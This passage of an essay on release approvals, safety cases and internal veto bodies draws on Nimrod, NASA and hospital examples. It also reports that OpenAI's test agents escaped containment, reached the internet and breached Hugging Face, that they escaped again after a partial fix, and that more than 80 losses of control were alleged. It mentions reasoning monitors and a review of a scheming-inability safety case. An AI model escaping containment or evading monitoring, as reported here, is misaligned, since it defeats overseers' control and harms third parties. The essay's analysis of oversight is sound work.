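| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach and announces its involvement |

Before the tests resumed, the security team blocked the route it knew about and removed exposed credentials. It had not found out whether the agents could get out another way, and they did within about a day. The leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the message board or understand its significance, even though another team had seen signs of it in May.

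OpenAI does not describe any written conditions for resuming the tests, so this was not a formal conditional approval. A list of open items might still have helped. If the team had recorded in May that agents were reaching the internet for unknown reasons, the people deciding in July whether to resume would have had to deal with it first.

OpenAI's staff had some reason to continue, because the crash could have looked like an ordinary technical fault and the company needed the tests to decide which safeguards its models required. The June advice is harder to defend, because staff had already connected the suspicious activity to the tests. OpenAI now accepts that it should have responded faster to some of the early signs.

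Not For Private Gain also quotes an OpenAI employee who said that "related incidents have been happening for a while". That would fit Vaughan's account of people growing used to warning signs, although a single remark is weak evidence.

Outsiders still know little about how OpenAI made these decisions. Not For Private Gain points out that the public does not know whether the board's safety committee heard about the earlier problems. OpenAI commissioned an outside investigation from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group. But Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. Those dates leave out the advice in June and the response to the crash.

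OpenAI has since introduced clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. The burden of proof is now on whoever wants to continue, whereas in June the tests went on because nobody had shown that they needed to stop.

A good rule for restarting would also require a test of the repair. OpenAI could have run a few agents on the rebuilt service under close monitoring and checked whether they could still reach the internet or each other. It already had a system that monitored models' written reasoning, but had not applied it to these tests. OpenAI later found that the current version of that system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

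A fixed delay is a poor substitute for such a test. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued in The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* that slowing down AI development should mean giving a company enough time to meet a safety standard rather than making it wait for a set period.

### Conditions that bind

A useful condition on an approval limits harm even if nobody meets it. It needs an owner, a deadline, a test that shows whether the problem is gone, and a cap on how many people use the system in the meantime. The approval should also lapse unless someone renews it. Without these safeguards, a condition may amount to little more than the "comprehensive management plan" that Queensland's payroll board accepted in place of repairs, or the "open" label that hazards still carried when officials accepted the safety case for Britain's Nimrod military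 aircraft.

The hospital's committee could write its approval like this:

*From 1 February, the system may sort messages for clinics that together receive no more than 2,000 urgent messages a month. The director of nursing is responsible for making sure that the supplier repairs the fault by 31 March. From 1 April, two nurses who cannot see the system's ranking label every message. The condition is met if the repaired system misses at most 6 of the next 6,000 urgent messages. This approval ends on 30 June unless the patient safety committee has seen that result and renews it.*

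The cap prevents most of the extra misses. At the pilot's miss rate, 2,000 urgent messages a month produce 4 misses above the limit, compared with 40 at full scale. Even if the supplier repairs nothing, there will be about 20 extra misses in the five months before the approval ends, instead of 200. The labelling also lets nurses find and answer missed messages, as long as it happens on the day the messages arrive.

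The hospital could have used the same test in a larger pilot. A good system can fail it by bad luck, so the committee should decide beforehand whether to allow a second test.

The end date means the approval lapses if nobody acts, which gives the supplier a reason to finish the repair. Under accelerated approval, by contrast, a drug normally stays on sale until the FDA or the manufacturer withdraws it, so the manufacturer benefits from delay. The hospital also has to keep its old way of sorting messages ready, because the committee will not let the approval lapse if nobody can sort them without the system.

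But renewals can become routine. Mulloy had to deal with the launch constraint before every shuttle flight, and he waived it each time, in effect renewing a short approval. The hospital can reduce that risk by allowing only one renewal and requiring new evidence for it. The person responsible for the repair should not also decide on the renewal.

### Loosening oversight in stages

A release can also start with strict oversight that loosens as evidence grows. On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes three stages of oversight. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, a doctor reviews each decision after the system makes it. After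 that, doctors check a weekly sample.

Basing the stages on the number of patients makes sense because a stage based on time could end with little evidence if few people used the system. By the rule of three, 100 patients without a serious error would show that the true rate of such errors is probably below 3%, and 500 would lower that limit to 0.6%. Those are weak guarantees for most of medicine, but they are more acceptable here because the system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

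The plan should also state how many errors would keep the system at its current stage or send it back to the previous one. Otherwise, a system that performs badly could move to the next stage and be given more freedom just because it reached patient 100.

Anthropic capped users differently. In April 2026, it restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability, giving access only to selected organisations so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software under Project Glasswing. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Its lead in exploiting flaws was a reason for caution, even if some of the alarm went too far.

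On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the model's safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. The restricted release had given some defenders about two months to work on their software before a comparable model became widely available.

This approach mainly protects against people who would misuse a model. It offers much less protection against a model that causes harm on its own, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during an internal test with no customers involved. To address that risk, a developer has to limit what the model can access as well as who can use it.

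### When waiting does more harm

Conditional approval is sometimes the better choice, because refusing a system can also hurt people. The FDA created accelerated approval during the HIV epidemic, when patients were dying while they waited for full trials. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an estimate that early access to cancer drugs through this programme had given 911,000 patients a total of 263,000 extra years of life by 2022, an average of about three and a half months each. More than half of the programme's confirmatory trials were late.

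The hospital could be in a similar position. The system would miss 40 more messages a month than the hospital's target allows, but patients may currently be getting something worse. If nurses working without the system miss 5 urgent messages per 1,000, they miss 100 of every 20,000, while the system would miss 80. Each month of delay would then mean 20 more missed messages. The committee would need better evidence of the nurses' rate than the old audit.

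Even then, the committee could approve a limited release in which the system moves the likely urgent messages to the front and nurses keep reading the routine ones. If the nurses can keep up, patients would get most of the benefit without depending on the system to catch every urgent message.

The case for conditional approval is strongest when the people who take the risk would also suffer from the delay, as with cancer patients who have run out of other treatments. The case also depends on whether the organisation can detect failures quickly and stop using the system if necessary. Most new AI models do not meet the first condition, because their users can keep using the previous model while they wait. A model that finds security holes may be an exception, since delay leaves those holes open, but the developer can give it first to the people who repair the software.

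## Signing without reviewing

To write its conditional approval, the hospital's committee had to know how often the system missed urgent messages and how many messages the clinics receive. Members could still have signed without reading the pilot's results, but they would not have known what cap to set or what repair to ask for.

Reviewers sometimes sign off on a release without reading the evidence. The record of such a review can look much like the record of a careful one, with a meeting, a stack of documents and all the required names.

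### How a review becomes a formality

The trouble often starts when an organisation sets the launch date before the review has taken place. Suppose the hospital tells patients that the system will start on a Monday, trains its nurses, and schedules the committee for the Friday before. Delaying the launch would now mean a public retraction, so a doubt that would have justified waiting a week in the autumn may no longer be enough.

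A fixed launch date also shortens the review if the pilot finishes late. The committee might receive 240 pages on Thursday afternoon. Reading them at two minutes a page would take eight hours, so most members would read only the summary, which the project team wrote.

More signatures do not necessarily make a serious flaw more likely to be caught. Suppose a careful reader has a 60% chance of noticing one. Three people who read carefully and independently would all miss it 0.4^3, or about 6%, of the time. If two of them trust the first and sign without reading, the flaw is missed 40% of the time. If all three skim because they expect the others to be careful, each might have only a 20% chance of noticing it, and all three would miss it 0.8^3, or about 51%, of the time. That is worse than having one careful reader, although an approver would probably find three signatures more reassuring.

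The evidence may also be one-sided, because the people who want approval usually write it. The UK Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* warns against safety cases that argue a system is safe without examining what might make it unsafe. It also summarises the work of Tim Kelly of the University of York, who described the "apologetic" safety case, which engineers write after finishing the design. By then, changing the design would be too expensive, so they look for reasons why each fault is acceptable.

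Kelly also warned about claims that make the facts look neater than they are. A safety case may claim that the engineers have dealt acceptably with every known hazard and cite the project's hazard log as proof. A reviewer who doesn't open the log has checked only that the claim has a reference.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in the air. It exploded six minutes after the first fire warning, killing all 14 people on board. The crew could not reach the part of the fuselage where the fire was, and that part had no fire suppression system. Charles Haddon-Cave, then a senior barrister, spent two years investigating why nobody had dealt with the danger earlier and published his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

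New regulations in September 2002 required safety cases for British military aircraft. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case. The Ministry of Defence team responsible for the aircraft did the third, and the defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser.

BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", according to the review's executive summary, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The two groups overlapped, so the percentages cannot be added. Hazard H73, the risk of a fire started by a hot-air duct, was in both. For many of the open hazards, BAE wrote only a vague recommendation for "further work".

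At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the ministry's team and QinetiQ the impression that it had finished the task and they could sign it off. Haddon-Cave found that the company deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards it had left open or unclassified.

QinetiQ could have discovered this by reading BAE's reports. But it never clarified its role as adviser, and it sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical handover meeting. Its staff asked no intelligent questions at the key meetings and later signed off the work without reading any of the reports.

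The ministry's team had given the project to a relatively junior person without adequate supervision and did not read the reports carefully either. After signing, the team had to settle the outstanding hazards itself, and it classified H73 as "Tolerable". Everyone could assume that someone else had checked, because the ministry had hired both the manufacturer and an independent adviser, and the adviser was looking at work by the company that knew the aircraft best.

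They also believed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, an article by a specialist who met Haddon-Cave during the inquiry, describes the safety case as a search for old documents showing that the aircraft was safe. When a duct burst on another Nimrod in November 2004, nobody considered what that meant for the safety case.

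A careful reader with some knowledge of the aircraft could have found serious errors in the safety case. As the Military Aviation Authority explains, it relied on a fire detection and suppression system in an area that had none. It also stated that the hot-air duct was used only while the engines started, although crews routinely used it throughout the flight to supply extra air conditioning.

Simple arithmetic would have exposed another error. The safety case put the likelihood of a leak from a fuel coupling at once in a million flying hours. By 2006, the operational aircraft were having about one such leak every two weeks, or 26 a year. If the estimate covered all the couplings on an aircraft, that many leaks would have required 26 million flying hours a year, or about 3,000 aircraft flying day and night.

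Operators at RAF Kinloss, a Nimrod base, knew better but had no chance to object to the safety case, because they did not know it existed. Anyone who wanted full access to it had to use a single computer terminal at a BAE site.

BAE accepted full responsibility for failings in its procedures and apologised, in a statement reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*. The Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash* records that the company had also said the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined". This is partly true, because most of the wreckage disappeared, but the uncertainty was mainly about where the fuel came from. Haddon-Cave considered three possible sources and had no doubt that the duct had ignited the fuel, so a proper assessment of H73 would have mattered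 whichever source was right.

Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss of the aircraft. The evidence doesn't quite support this, because people can identify a hazard and still accept it, as NASA's managers did before Challenger. But the ministry could not make a sensible decision about H73 when neither its own team nor its adviser had read the reports.

### Why reviewers go along

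Some reviewers who sign without reading are careless or short of time. Others may have a stake in an earlier decision. An approver who passed a system at the previous review may feel that refusing it now would mean admitting a mistake. Psychologists call the tendency to stick with a failing course of action "escalation of commitment."

In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) had 240 business students play a company's financial executive. Some chose which of two divisions would receive research money, while others learned that a previous executive had made the choice. They then found out whether the chosen division had done well or badly, and divided another $20 million between the two. Students whose own choice had failed gave that division the most, about $13 million on average. Students gave the division about $9 million when the previous executive had made the failed choice.

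Later studies have supported this only in part. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one failed attempt, by Białek and colleagues in 2021, and one with mixed results, by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt in 2022. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support from a preregistered replication, in which the researchers fixed their plan in advance. Personal responsibility may still affect approvers, but the experiment is too weak a basis for assuming that it usually does.

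Approvers may also go along because other people respect persistence. *Staying the course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021) reports three preregistered experiments with 3,888 participants in total. Observers considered people who stuck with a losing decision more trustworthy than people who changed course, and entrusted them with 29% more money. The people who persisted did in fact behave in a more trustworthy way. But if colleagues judge release decisions the same way, an approver who correctly reverses an earlier approval may lose some of those colleagues' trust.

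One possible remedy is process accountability, which means judging people by how they made a decision instead of how it turned out. They have to show that they looked at the evidence, including the evidence against their earlier choice. Judging them by the outcome gives them a reason to keep hoping that a bad project will succeed.

Staw later helped compare several ways of reducing escalation. Students chose a product to support, learned that it had done badly, and decided how much more to spend on it. Two of the most effective remedies were judging students on their decision process and setting a minimum result in advance, then changing course if the product missed it. The second remedy is close to a release criterion. Making failure less threatening also helped.

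Laboratory results do not always hold in real workplaces. Kenneth Dunegan, a management researcher, tested two of Staw's recommendations in a functioning organisation. He found conditional support for giving the later decision to someone other than the person who made the first one, but not for reducing the risks of failure.

Process accountability can also produce more paperwork instead of more thought. In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, a speech to the oil and gas industry, Haddon-Cave (2013) warned of "false comfort" in compliance, because people can concentrate on the procedure and lose sight of the danger. Reviewers judged on whether a form is complete can fill it in without understanding the evidence. It would be better to judge them on a task that requires that understanding, such as explaining the best reason to refuse approval.

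### Testing against a launch date

OpenAI's release of GPT-4o in May 2024 is an early example from AI. In July 2024, the *Washington Post* reported that the company had compressed its tests for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet a launch date set by its leaders, and had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. OpenAI said it had not cut corners on safety, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the team responsible for the tests told the newspaper that there had been enough time to complete them, but conceded that this was not the best way to do them.

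Both accounts may be accurate. A week can be enough to run a set of tests, especially automated ones, and nothing suggests that GPT-4o had a catastrophic ability that the testers missed. But a week leaves little time to investigate a strange result or repair a safeguard. If the tests had gone badly, the staff would have had to ask the company's leaders to cancel a launch they had already scheduled.

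Testing periods seem to have become shorter after that. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some staff and outside testers only days to evaluate its newest models. Testers of GPT-4, released in 2023, had six months, and one said some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation, and was confident in its methods.

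The number of days is therefore a crude measure. A computer can repeat last year's tests overnight, but people still need time to try new approaches, and approvers need time to read what the testers found. The *Financial Times* also reported concerns that OpenAI sometimes tested an earlier version of a model than the one it released. A company can reasonably start testing before a model is finished, as long as the approver knows which results come from the final version and how the model has changed since the earlier tests.

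### Automated risk review at Meta

Companies can also speed up reviews by taking people out of most of them. In May 2025, NPR reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its product risk assessments. Human reviewers had previously examined most changes for risks such as privacy violations and harm to young users. Under the new system, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an instant decision listing the risks and the requirements for addressing them. The team would then confirm that it had met those requirements.

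Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and would keep using human experts for "novel and complex issues". It also said it was auditing the automated decisions. But NPR had seen internal documents in which the company considered automating reviews in more sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

There is a good case for automating some of this work. A person who approves dozens of trivial changes a day is likely to stop reading them and may miss the one that matters. If software handles the routine changes properly, experts can spend more time on the difficult ones.

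However, the most important decision then becomes whether a change is low-risk, and that depends on answers from a team that wants to launch. Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes and sends 900 of them through automated review. If the questionnaire wrongly classifies 2% of those as low-risk, 18 risky changes are released without any human review. An audit of 50 randomly chosen automated decisions would have about a 65% chance of including at least one of the 18.

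An audit could therefore work, but only if the auditors choose cases at random and examine each change itself. If they only check that the software followed its rules, they will approve wrong decisions based on wrong questionnaire answers. Meta could answer much of the criticism by publishing how many automated decisions it audits and how many of those its experts would have made differently.

### Signs that can be counted

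A signature doesn't show how carefully someone read the evidence, but an organisation can keep records that make an empty review easier to spot. Each of the following measures can be gamed, so exactly what the organisation counts matters.

| Measure | Worrying sign | How people can game it | What to count instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of reviews that changed a decision | No changes over many reviews | Count small edits as changes, or submit a plan with an obvious fault for reviewers to remove | Refusals, delays, new restrictions and repairs |
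| Time from receiving the evidence to signing | Less time than it takes to read | Send an early draft and replace it just before the meeting | Time since the last important change to the evidence |
| Questions recorded | None, or only questions about wording | Ask easy questions that the team has prepared for | Questions that led to new evidence or a correction |
| Dissents recorded | None, even on close decisions | Appoint a token dissenter, or persuade real ones to object only in private | Written objections, with the approver's reply to each |
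| Waivers refused | The approver grants every request | Invent requests in order to refuse them, or avoid needing waivers by reinterpreting the rule | All missed criteria, including those released without a waiver |

A committee that has never changed a decision may still be reviewing well if it has seen few proposals. Suppose 1 in 10 proposals has a serious flaw, and good reviewers find half of those flaws. They would change 5% of decisions, so the chance that they change none of the first 40 is 0.95^40, or 13%. The chance that they change none of the first 100 is only 0.6%, so someone should check how a committee with that record reviews proposals.

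A low share can also have an innocent explanation, because project teams that expect a demanding review may fix problems before they submit anything. An auditor can check for this by looking for repairs the team made in the weeks before the review. A high share is also ambiguous, since a committee that changes half of all proposals may be reviewing carefully or receiving poor work.

These measures are most useful when an auditor looks at them together. If managers turn one into a target, such as five recorded questions per meeting, reviewers will meet it whether or not they review more carefully.

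A more direct test is to plant mistakes. Before a review, someone outside the project could insert five errors into the reviewers' copy. One might be a safeguard that does not exist, like the Nimrod's imaginary fire suppression system. A reader who catches each error 60% of the time would miss all five about 1% of the time (0.4^5), while someone who reads only the summary will probably miss them all. Reviewers should know that the organisation does this, and somebody must correct the errors before the approver decides. Reviewers could still game the test by hunting for planted errors and ignoring weaknesses in the argument, so it detects unread documents better than it measures good judgement.

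### Making reviewers read

The simplest protection is to leave the launch date open until the review is over. If that is impossible, the organisation can set a minimum reading period that restarts whenever the evidence changes significantly. The hospital could require five working days between the final pilot report and the meeting. The project team would then have a reason to finish on time, because late evidence would delay the launch instead of shortening the review.

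Someone should also write the case against release, because developers who write their own safety cases are prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what they already believe. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six outside reviewers tried to counter this. Google DeepMind had argued in its safety case that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The reviewers looked for flaws in every step, brainstormed arguments for the opposite conclusion, and developed the three most promising ones in detail.

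Google DeepMind had argued that people under ordinary supervision cannot cause severe harm, so a model under similar supervision would need to be as good at hiding its actions as the best humans to cause such harm. The reviewers found a weakness in this central part of the argument and pointed to two accidents. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Nobody had to hide anything in either case, because someone with the right access had made a mistake that ordinary checks failed to stop.

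The accidents show that the safety case needed a better argument, not that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. The review took about four person-months, which suggests that a committee can do little with a similar document overnight. A reviewer inside the company could probably work faster, since the six reviewers had only limited contact with Google DeepMind. They also could not tell whether the company had used the safety case when it decided to release the model. A company that publishes a safety case should say whether it did, because a review that finishes after the decision cannot change it.

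The person who writes the case against release needs real doubts and enough time, or the exercise may become another formality. At the hospital, half a page might be enough to explain that the pilot was too small to rule out a miss rate of nearly 8 per 1,000, that the supplier has not explained any of the 6 misses, and that nurses may stop checking the routine messages once they trust the system. The approver should have to answer each point in writing.

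Signatures can be more informative as well. British defence procedure distinguishes between agreeing that a safety report fairly describes the situation, endorsing it as consistent with policy and good practice, and authorising its release, which includes accepting the remaining risk. A signature that leaves this unclear lets everyone assume that somebody else did the checking. A member of the hospital's committee could write:

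*I read the whole pilot report and the 6 missed messages. I did not read the supplier's security assessment, and I am relying on the head of IT for that. The strongest reason to refuse is that the true miss rate could be four times our limit.*

A signature like this takes a few minutes to write, and the approver can see from it which documents nobody has read. QinetiQ's representatives could not have signed a truthful version without revealing that they had not opened BAE's reports. People can still lie, but falsely claiming to have read a particular document is riskier than giving a vague signature, especially if the organisation sometimes plants errors.

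Reviewers should also talk to the people who use the system. Haddon-Cave recommends asking "Can you show me?" and "Can you prove it?" Someone claiming that the Nimrod had fire suppression around the duct would have struggled to answer either question. The hospital's reviewers could spend a morning in a pilot clinic watching what nurses do with messages the system marks as routine.

It helps to decide in advance what will happen if the reviewer refuses approval. The Ministry of Defence's guidance on safety cases includes a section on what to do when a safety case shows that the system is not safe enough. If the project plan sets aside time and money for that outcome, refusal is a normal result of the review. Otherwise, the reviewer has to explain where the money will come from.

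Thorough reviews take a lot of work, and if an organisation demands one for every small change, people will probably start signing without reading again. It should save them for releases that could do serious harm, and ask fewer people to sign. For most of the hospital's decisions, one person who has read everything and another who has tried to argue against the decision would be more useful than many signatures.

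## Who inside the organisation can refuse

Someone who has read all the evidence may still be unable to stop a release. For example, a hospital's director of nursing might study the pilot report for an AI system and refuse to sign. If the project manager can ask the head of IT to sign instead, the system can still go live.

Organisations often try to prevent this by giving a person or group the power to refuse a release. Some of these people and groups have delayed releases. In other cases, those who wanted to launch overruled them or never asked them.

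### What a refusal requires

A body that is meant to stop releases needs formal authority, because an organisation can ignore advice without breaking any rule. Requiring a committee's approval is also a stronger check than giving it a right to object, because busy people often do nothing, and the launch then goes ahead unless it needs their approval.

The people who can refuse a release should not depend on the launch for their budget or be responsible for meeting its date. They need their own staff, because otherwise they will learn about the system mainly from the team that built it. They also need to see the evidence early enough for that team to act on an objection.

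Finally, they have to be able to disagree without ruining their careers. The Sun Journal reports that in June 2024, a month after OpenAI's hurried tests of GPT-4o, several current and former employees signed an open letter asking AI companies to exempt staff from confidentiality agreements so they could warn regulators and the public about safety risks.

Suppose a committee can stop a dangerous release only if it hears about the problem in time, understands it, is willing to refuse, and has its refusal upheld. A weakness in one of these areas can make the others nearly useless. If each condition independently has an 80% chance of being met, the committee succeeds 41% of the time (0.8^4). If the chance of hearing in time is only 20%, that drops to 10%. Giving this committee a veto that nobody can override would raise its success rate only to 13%, whereas better access to evidence could bring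 it back to 41%. Formal powers are the easiest part to write into a policy, so an organisation may improve them first even when the main weakness is elsewhere.

### The main designs

The simplest design is a safety officer, a senior person who must approve every release. Everyone knows who is responsible, so nobody can assume that someone else did the checking, as people did with the Nimrod. But a single officer is easy to replace or win over.

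An advisory group brings together people who know about different risks and makes a recommendation to whoever decides. Its voting rule can matter as much as its membership. Suppose a group has three members, and each has a 50% chance of objecting to a seriously flawed system and a 5% chance of objecting to a sound one. If they judge independently, the number of objections needed to block a release has a large effect:

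| Objections needed to block a release | Flawed systems blocked | Sound systems blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One | 88% | 14% |
| Two | 50% | 0.7% |
| Three | 13% | under 0.1% |

If refusing a release required consensus, most flawed systems would get through. Letting any member block a release catches far more of them but also delays some good systems. A sensible compromise is to let one objection trigger further investigation and leave the final decision to refuse to the whole group.

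A board committee has authority over the chief executive, which an officer or an advisory group usually lacks. However, its members are mostly part-time and depend on executives to tell them what is happening.

Large companies, especially banks, often divide responsibility for risk among three groups, known as the three lines of defence. The first line is the team that builds and runs the AI system and manages its risks. The second is a separate risk function that sets the rules and challenges the team's decisions. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board. Auditors can find out whether the risk function opened the test results even if they cannot interpret them. But they often review a decision after it has been made, so they are more likely to improve the next release than to stop the current one.

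The fifth design is a technical authority, which takes control of the safety requirements away from the project. The project manager keeps the budget and the deadline, but someone else owns the technical standards, and the manager has to ask that person for a waiver.

### NASA after Columbia

NASA adopted this design after another disaster. On 1 February 2003, the space shuttle Columbia broke apart as it returned to Earth, killing all seven people on board. A piece of insulating foam had damaged its left wing during launch. Foam had come off on many earlier flights, and NASA had grown used to it, just as it had grown used to damaged O-rings before the Challenger disaster. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but managers did not obtain them.

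The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded in 2003 that the shuttle programme had too much control over its own safety. Its managers were responsible for cost and schedule and could also waive technical requirements. The board told NASA to create an independent technical authority that would be responsible for those requirements and be the only body able to waive them. The authority would also decide which events counted as anomalies and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

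Independent control of the release criteria would have changed several decisions in the earlier cases. Lawrence Mulloy would have had to persuade someone who did not need the shuttle to fly before he could waive the launch constraint on Challenger's boosters. In Queensland, the payroll board could not have reclassified major defects as minor if another body had controlled the definitions.

NASA eventually divided the role among engineering, safety and medical authorities that report to headquarters separately from the project. In June 2006, the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam could still come off parts of its fuel tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to launch anyway, and Discovery flew safely in July. Scolese and O'Connor had recorded their objections but had not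 appealed, because the crew could have waited for rescue on the International Space Station if the shuttle had been damaged.

A single safe flight does not show that Griffin was right. He did hear the objection directly, from officials who were not responsible for the launch date, and he had to defend his decision in public. Before the Challenger launch, the senior officials who approved it never learned that Thiokol's engineers had objected. The new system made sure that the decision-maker knew about objections but left that person free to overrule them.

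### What AI developers have put in writing

Few AI developers describe anything comparable in their safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies for SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses how AI companies manage risk. It used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. It gave each company a percentage score on every criterion, with supporting quotations, reasoning and suggested improvements.

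Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and Cohere the lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. The median for risk governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them, was 20%. A company that matched the best score any company achieved on each governance criterion would get 75%, so the typical company was 55 percentage points short of what others had already committed to. The gap for risk analysis was 22 points. Low governance scores are harder to excuse, because a company can appoint a risk officer without any scientific breakthrough, while nobody yet knows how to do some parts of AI risk analysis.

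Across the twelve companies, the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. Anthropic scored 75%, while Microsoft, Cohere and the Abu Dhabi company G42 each scored 25% for mentioning a related role. Seven companies scored zero for involving internal audit. Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" even for steps as serious as pausing development, and did not make clear who makes the final decision or holds a veto. An approver could usually go ahead after a failed test without breaking a written go/no-go rule.

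These scores cover what companies have written down, and the researchers acknowledge that practice may differ. A company might have a powerful safety officer whom its framework never mentions, or one whose written powers are ignored. The scoring also involves judgement, and one of the researchers, Siméon Campos, had helped develop the risk management framework that the criteria come from. The study is good evidence that outsiders cannot hold most companies to a clear decision process, but weaker evidence about how those companies behave.

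### OpenAI's advisory group and board committee

OpenAI's written rules do lag behind its actual structure, because the restructuring in October 2025 gave the board's Safety and Security Committee new powers.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence first, but it cannot stop a release alone because the company's leaders can reject its recommendations. Its role is also less secure than the Preparedness Framework suggests. Not For Private Gain points out that this framework makes the group responsible for determining whether a model has crossed a threshold and has sufficient safeguards, but that the company's legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, does not.

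The Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, can require safeguards or halt a release. It has these powers under agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. When the company's directors make safety and security decisions, they must consider only its mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity, not shareholders' financial interests.

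The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that it had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He added that its questions and requests for more data had delayed models many other times, and that nobody had pushed back.

This testimony is encouraging but hard to interpret. Two formal requests in 10 reviews would suggest an active committee, but two in 100 would not. Executives may not have resisted because they respect the committee, or because the delays were short and cost little. OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra was a more expensive refusal, but the head of safety systems, who is not on the committee, gave the public explanation. OpenAI could make the record more informative by publishing the date and length of each delay, the reason for it, and the number of reviews that led to no delay.

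The limits of the committee's power are also unclear, because OpenAI has not publicly explained which decisions count as "safety and security". If executives can classify a decision as a product matter, they may be able to bypass the committee without overruling it.

### Staff and overlapping boards

The committee consists of part-time board members, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The nonprofit had hired people to make grants and run its operations, but in September 2026 it still had no chief executive.

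Part-time committee members could easily have too much to read. In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and its nonprofit over the Hugging Face breach. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI reported losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. At four hours per incident, a committee member would need 320 hours, or eight full working weeks, to understand 80 of them. Somebody has to select the most serious incidents, and a committee without its own staff has to let the company do it.

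OpenAI's spokesperson told CBS News that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI developer has identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on the allegations, but the nonprofit is a defendant, so its board members now have a legal as well as an ethical reason to find out what the company is doing.

Overlapping boards create a different difficulty. At the time of Not For Private Gain's assessment, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the company's board. The others had to protect the mission in one role and look after the business in the other. Two directors recently added to both boards each ran a company that was a notable OpenAI customer. This does not prove that the directors would put revenue first, but a body meant to resist commercial pressure should have more members who are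 not exposed to it.

The agreements required a second nonprofit-only director within a year of the restructuring. OpenAI appears to have met that requirement in September by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who worked at the company from 2017 to 2021. TuttoTech's *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026) reports that Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and its safety committee, and that he can attend the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer.

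Christiano brings technical knowledge to the OpenAI board and is openly worried about AI. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at about 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three, and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. After writing that publicly, Christiano will find it awkward to approve a doubtful release without asking questions. But one more part-time board member cannot replace staff who can examine the evidence every day.

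### Reviews between stages

In November 2026, OpenAI announced safety reviews between stages. They give reviewers a chance to object before the company has promised anything to customers, and they make someone consider the risks of internal use separately from those of release.

OpenAI wrote in the announcement that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee. That wording allows the company to approve some transitions without either body. Replacing "may" with "must" for the most capable models would make this a much stronger rule.

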